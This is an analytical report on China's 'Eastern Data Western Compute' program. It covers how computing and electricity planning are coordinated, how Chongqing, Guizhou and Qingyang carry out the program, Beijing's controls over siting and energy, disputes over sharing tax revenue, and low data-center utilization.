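No agency controls both computing and electricity, so the agencies have to plan the two together. Chinese officials call this compute-electricity coordination (算电协同). It first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2026 and is also in the new five-year plan.

The main document so far is an action plan on AI and energy from the NEA, the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA. Their notice on the plan is dated April 8 and became public on May 8. The same agencies founded EDWC, except that the CAC was the fourth member instead of the NDA.

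The NEA appears to have led the work on the notice. Xinhua's *四部门发文促进人工智能与能源双向赋能* (2026) lists the NEA before 会同 ("together with") and the other three agencies after it. The notice also has an NEA document number, although its title lists the NDRC first. An agency that the NDRC manages can thus lead a joint policy in its own specialty.

The plan contains 29 tasks and aims to greatly improve the supply of clean energy to AI computing by 2030. One task is to pilot gigawatt-scale AI computing facilities built together with their energy systems, according to Brokerage China's *利好来了，万亿赛道迎来大消息* (2026). The plan also encourages experiments with direct supply from nuclear power and hydrogen.

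In June, Wang Hongzhi explained how the NEA wants coordination to work:

- **Planning:** In the west, agencies should plan the computing hubs together with large wind and solar bases. In the east, they should plan smaller computing sites together with local power sources and microgrids.
- **Market rules:** Suitable data centers should be able to connect directly to green power and earn money by adjusting their electricity use.
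- **Operation:** Urgent computing jobs should get a guaranteed power supply, while jobs that can wait should move to times when the grid has power to spare.

The last of these extends the program's original distinction between urgent and delay-tolerant work. In 2021 planners used that distinction to decide where a job should run, and they now also want to use it to decide when the job should run.

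In 2024, for example, the state power company Huadian began a project in Inner Mongolia's Horinger cluster that sends wind and solar power to a data center through dedicated lines. The first phase has 360 megawatts of generating capacity and supplies 43 percent of the center's electricity. A control system compares the weather forecast with the computing load. When wind and sun are plentiful, it charges batteries and lets the servers run at full speed. When output falls, it draws on the batteries. Huadian expected the later phases, due in 2026, to raise the share of direct green power above 86 percent. Xinhua reported that the NDA selected the project as a model.

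Energy has also changed the program's layout, which officials now describe as "8+10+3": eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for the coordinated development of computing and electricity. Xinhua's September report doesn't name the three zones, but it presents Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs, as an example of turning wind and solar power into computing. A region with enough cheap green power can now argue for computing investment even if it wasn't chosen as a hub in 2021.

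The official press has discussed the problems fairly openly. A China Economic Net commentary, *做好算电"协同"文章* (2026), says that computing and renewable energy plans are poorly connected in some places, and that the people behind projects keep separate accounts (各算各账). It warns that when plans are badly matched, new data centers can strain a local grid while renewable power elsewhere lacks buyers. Many data centers also still use power at a constant rate, so they offer little of the flexibility that the NEA hopes for.

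Demand for computing can surge within months, but new grid lines take much longer, and *Economic Daily* reported that this mismatch had already appeared in some regions. A researcher quoted in the article recommended that new computing facilities get their green power and storage at the same time as their servers, so that developers don't build first and look for electricity later. Pricing rules for direct green power were also incomplete.

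The complaint about separate accounts concerns local projects, but the division of work among central agencies makes such behavior easier. The translation in *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) shows that the four agencies addressed their notice to four sets of provincial departments, which handle development planning, energy, industry and data. Each has its own superior in Beijing and its own targets. Provincial leaders have to bring these departments together before a wind farm and a data center can share one plan.

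## How do provinces carry out the program, and where do they clash with Beijing?

Provinces carry out the program through their own offices and companies. Data bureaus coordinate the work, development commissions screen projects, industrial parks supply the land, and state telecom operators do much of the investing. Provinces and Beijing clash mainly over how much to build. Beijing wants large data centers to be concentrated in the hubs and well used, but a local government benefits from the construction even if the centers attract few customers.

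### The local machinery

A city data bureau does many of the NDA's jobs on a smaller scale. Nanjing's bureau drafts the plan for where to put the city's digital infrastructure and coordinates its construction, according to the bureau's budget document (南京市数据局, 2026). In 2026 it also planned to develop a city computing network platform and prepare to form an alliance of computing companies. But the bureau is also the city's government services office, and nearly a quarter of its budget of about 130 million yuan goes to the center that runs the 12345 public hotline. The NDA can guide a bureau like this one, but the city's leaders control its money and staff.

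Local development commissions, the NDRC's counterparts, put projects into local plans and usually run the energy review that a new data center has to pass.

Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?* describes how local governments in the clusters build data-center parks and offer operators incentives such as subsidies, tax breaks and discounted land. The value of the tax breaks and discounted land is hard to establish, according to the article. City-owned companies also make deals with data-center operators, such as the ten-year cooperation agreement that Zhangjiakou's urban investment company signed with Chindata in 2022, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*.

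By May 2024, China Mobile and China Telecom were the top investors in the clusters, followed by Huawei, according to Sinocities' count of completed and planned projects. The central government owns the telecom operators, but their provincial branches also have local interests. For example, Zhang Li, who headed China Mobile's Guizhou branch and sat on the province's political advisory body, wanted Guizhou to polish its "golden signboards", such as its status as a national hub, to win favorable central policies and attract investment, according to the electronics industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2024).

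### Chongqing's plan for 2027

Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, shares a hub with Chengdu. On June 15, 2026, its government issued a computing plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, with ten indicators. These five bear most directly on the program:

| Indicator | 2025 result | 2026 goal | 2027 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent computing available for dispatch (PFLOPS) | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
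| Companies using computing services | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Connected computing platforms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Computing operators | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Green share of power at new data centers | – | 80% | 80% |

The goal for companies is a good sign because it gives officials a reason to look for customers as well as sites. To reach it, the city plans to expand its computing vouchers, which lower the price for users, and encourages its districts to issue their own. But none of the ten indicators measures how full the racks are or how much of the computing power is used. The city wants much better use of general-purpose computing but sets no numerical target for it.

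Chongqing's plan has fourteen tasks and lists the responsible departments after each one. The big data bureau is listed for all fourteen and comes first on eleven. The development commission is listed for ten but never comes first. If the order indicates who leads, as it usually does in Chinese documents, the data bureau has a stronger position in Chongqing than the NDA has in Beijing.

Other departments are listed first in areas where they have the expertise. The economy and information commission, which handles industry, is first for AI applications and computing hardware. The Chongqing Communications Administration, MIIT's local branch, is first for transmission networks. The plan calls for a better mechanism for coordinating departments but doesn't specify who should run it.

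Chongqing also wants to use computing in Xinjiang, over 2,000 kilometers away. Under the "Xinjiang computing into Chongqing" (疆算入渝) project, the city supports companies that help build a Chongqing computing base in Xinjiang on market terms. The base would have AI clusters of at least ten thousand chips each. The two sides would also build a high-speed backbone link with two separate routes. The big data bureau and the development commission are responsible for the base, and the communications administration and the big data bureau are responsible for the link.

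This arrangement addresses the west's usual difficulty finding customers, since the host has a likely one before the servers arrive. It could also help Chongqing reach its target of 100,000 PFLOPS. The main indicator counts computing "available for dispatch" and doesn't require the machines to be in Chongqing, so capacity in Xinjiang might count. The plan includes a commitment to improve cooperation between the two governments, but it doesn't specify how they would divide the tax revenue or GDP.

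Chongqing, a hub city, is helping to build up a region that the original map left out. It is also adding capacity at home, where the plan supports new green computing facilities in outlying southeastern and northeastern districts.

### Guizhou and Qingyang

Guizhou was building large data centers years before the hub plan, and it could then cite its national status as another reason to build more. In its 2024 work report, the province set a target of 200,000 AI chips and aimed to rank among the regions with the most AI computing power, 中国电子报 reported.

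Qingyang, in Gansu, developed largely through the program. Sinocities lists it with Zhongwei, in Ningxia, as a new center that emerged from the 2021 plan. Its city government aimed for 300,000 new racks by the end of 2025 and a core digital industry with an output of 100 billion yuan, far more than the city had built before (杨 and 何). Huawei and the three state telecom operators planned data centers there.

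Guizhou had many empty data center racks despite its head start. In a May 2025 article cited by Hanso, a Beijing telecom association put rack use at 34 to 41 percent in Guizhou's Gui'an and in Qingyang and Zhongwei.

### Beijing's levers

**Energy quotas** give companies a reason to choose a cluster. Outside the clusters, a data center has to compete with factories for the local quota. The 2021 hub plan promised help with quotas to data centers inside them. That help became more valuable in November 2021, when the NDRC classified data centers as a high-energy industry. A manager at a leading data-center company told 杨 and 何 that the energy review was the hardest hurdle.

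The July 2024 action plan tightened the review of new data center projects. Officials now have to check a project's plan for using renewable energy. Local governments can also make a developer offset a new center's energy use by closing inefficient old centers. These rules probably matter most in the east, where energy is scarce, and less in western provinces with surplus wind power.

**Siting rules** limit what a locality can offer or approve. Under a December 2021 policy from the four founding bodies, local governments should not, in principle, give land or tax breaks to new data centers outside the hubs. The 2024 plan repeated the "rigid constraint" wording and the goal of placing 60 percent of new capacity in hub regions.

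The 2024 plan also set a bar for individual cities. If a city has data centers that have run for more than a year, and its overall rack-up rate is below 50 percent, it should not plan new clusters or new large data centers. The rule has several gaps:

- It applies only "in principle".
- A city building its first data centers has none older than a year, so the rule doesn't cover it.
- Racks full of idle servers count the same as racks full of busy ones.

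Enforcement in the clusters appears to have been weak. The NDRC had set a minimum average rack-up rate of 65 percent for clusters, and the three in the May 2025 figures were far below it. If the rates for the whole cities were similar, the 50 percent threshold should have stopped new large projects there. Yet all three clusters had data centers under construction in October 2026, according to CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026). Rack use may have recovered by then, or officials may have granted exceptions.

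**Project screening** came next, to check demand before construction starts. Reuters (2025) reported in July that the NDRC was assessing data centers nationwide, citing two people familiar with the matter and a document it had seen. The commission had tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. Developers would need a purchase agreement for their computing power and would have to meet a minimum utilization ratio, which was not specified.

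Signed customers are a better test of demand for a data center than full racks, because they are harder to fake and can be checked before the money is spent. Zhongwei has adopted a similar rule. It rewards data-center builders only after they have found clients and installed the equipment, Hanso writes.

Over 100 projects were canceled in the 18 months before the Reuters report, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The screening can't explain most of these cancellations, since it began only a few months before the report. Reuters linked them to local governments' own worries about returns.

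### Why provinces keep building

A data center is a large investment that local officials can start quickly. In roughly the first three and a half months of 2022, work began on 25 projects in the ten clusters, and the NDRC credited them with driving over 190 billion yuan of investment (杨 and 何). Such investment is useful to a governor with a growth target even if the server racks are never filled.

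Provinces also compete with each other. In early 2024, the work reports of Guizhou, Anhui, Shandong, Tianjin and Sichuan all included computing plans, though only some of them have much spare energy. Zhongwei later aimed for 800 EFLOPS by 2027, a goal Hanso considered unfeasible. The five-year plans that 31 provinces drew up for 2026–2030 mention AI more than 1,400 times, an average of about 45 each, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). The provinces are clearly pursuing the same industry, although the newspaper says they are following different paths.

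At a July 2025 meeting on urban development, Xi Jinping complained that new projects were always AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025)). In the version of the speech published by the Party journal Qiushi (2026), he told cities to build on their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition".

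That is difficult partly because a city that can no longer count on selling land to housing developers has to find growth elsewhere, and a nationally favored industry is an obvious choice. Xi said in the same speech that "land finance", local governments' reliance on income from land, was hard to sustain. Beijing has also sent a mixed message, asking in 2026 for both faster construction of the computing network and more order.

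A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments build without considering the market because they expect government bodies and state firms to buy. In 2022, for example, a data center in Jinchang, a nickel-mining city about 800 kilometers west of Qingyang, had rented out more than 2,000 of its first 2,543 racks, mostly to local government departments and state firms. Staff had visited internet companies to find customers for the next phase and had little success, but construction was under way anyway (杨 and 何).

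Xinjiang went further, although it is not one of the program's hubs. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centers rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in 2025 up to the July report, most of it in Xinjiang. That money went west, but outside the clusters that the program had chosen. Chongqing's later deal may provide a customer for some of that capacity.

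### Who gets the tax and the GDP?

When an eastern company runs its software in a western data center, the west supplies the land and power, but much of the value goes to the company's home city. Wang Jiandong, an official at the State Information Center, a government research body, told 杨 and 何 in 2022 that a data center produces an estimated 11,000 yuan of output for each ton of coal (or its energy equivalent) it uses. He estimated that the wider digital industry gains 888,000 yuan per ton, and that other industries gain about 3.6 million yuan by going digital.

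By these figures, the data center's own output is about a quarter of one percent of the total. The multipliers look high, and Wang was speaking in favor of the program. But even if they are several times too high, a western city would get only a small part of the benefit, while all the energy use would count as its own.

Wang therefore called for a "reasonable" way to share GDP and tax between eastern cities and those in the center and west. Wang also wanted officials to consider the wider benefits when they judge a data center's energy use per unit of GDP. A telecom official in Inner Mongolia, which hosts data centers, made the same complaint, saying that they had not yet done much for the region's growth, jobs or tax revenue.

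There still seems to be no general rule for splitting EDWC's benefits. The 2024 action plan called for a better system for distributing them and encouraged "computing enclaves" (算力飞地), in which one region develops computing capacity on another's territory, but it gave no formula. The plan assigned the section containing this task to the NDRC, the finance ministry, the central bank, the financial regulator and the tax administration, but not to the NDA.

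Two years later, experts were still asking for such arrangements. In *Economic Daily*'s *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026), Zhao Xiaofang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences recommended a mechanism for sharing benefits among the parties involved in dispatching computing jobs. Individual governments can make their own deals, as Chongqing and Xinjiang may have done, but each pair has to negotiate from scratch.

A western government that gets no share of what eastern users earn has to rely on what it can count locally, mostly construction and electricity sales. An eastern government has little reason to send work away if the tax revenue goes with it. Both incentives favor building more data centers, in the west and the east.

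### Has computing moved west?

In March 2026 the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity, according to *Economic Daily*. This suggests that the program has concentrated capacity in the hubs, and they probably met the goal of hosting 60 percent of new computing capacity, at least for intelligent computing. But the figure isn't evidence of a move west, because it includes the hubs around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and could rise even if every new server went to the east.

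*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* (Irene and Nick, ChinaTalk, 2026) argues that most of the new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. It lists the top ten provinces for computing, based on 2025 data from a research institute under MIIT. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu are the top three, and the only western regions on the list, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are fourth and fifth.

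They also question the financial case for going west. A ChinaTalk colleague estimated that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a large AI data center, because the chips and the building are so expensive. If that is right, cheap western power matters much less for AI than for the older data centers planners had in mind in 2021.

The cost argument is strong, but the ranking is weaker evidence because it shows where computing was in 2025, not where it was added. About 80 percent of the racks were in the east when the program began, so eastern provinces might still rank highest even if the western share had doubled. Hebei's first place is also partly what the planners wanted, since the province contains the Zhangjiakou cluster. The paper acknowledges that half of the hubs were never remote, so its criticism applies more to the program's name than to its plan.

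The evidence on unused capacity is more damaging. Irene and Nick cite a report in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* on an intelligent computing center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. Less than half of its rack space was filled, and its installed servers were less than 30 percent utilized, so the center used less than about 15 percent of the capacity it would have had with full racks. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

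Four sources told Reuters that the western data centers it examined in 2025 were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. High network charges are one cause of the low use. A dedicated line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month to rent, Hanso reports, which can be three quarters of a job's total cost. Analysts joked about "Eastern Data, Western Storage" because many western centers ended up mainly storing data.

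Demand seems to have improved since then. In October 2026, CCTV reported that orders in Zhongwei had grown so much that builders were preparing to work through the winter, and that a data center in Qingyang with more than 12,000 racks was about to open fully for training and running AI models. CCTV is a state broadcaster and gave no figures for orders or utilization, but its reports fit the national surge in AI use. A researcher at the NDRC's energy institute told *Economic Daily* that the imbalance between regions had eased considerably. Another expert in the same article described idle computing alongside unmet demand, so the new orders have not reached everyone.

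The most systematic study, *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素* (Dong, Dong and Ma, 2026), compares how firms' use of data changed after 2021 in hub areas and elsewhere. It covers companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2014 to 2023 and measures each firm's use of data by scoring the text of its annual reports against themes in government data policy. The program raised the score by 12.9 percent of the average, and the result held when the study used digital patents as the measure instead.

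The study provides reasonable evidence that firms in hub areas benefited, although its data cover only the first two years after the hub plan. It classifies firms by where they are based and doesn't track where their computing runs. It also finds that the program reduced economic inequality between districts of the same city, but it doesn't measure the gap between east and west.

The effect on firms was stronger in the eastern hubs. The paper suggests that western centers were supporting eastern companies with storage and offline analysis, as the program intended. But eastern firms could equally have gained from new data centers nearby.
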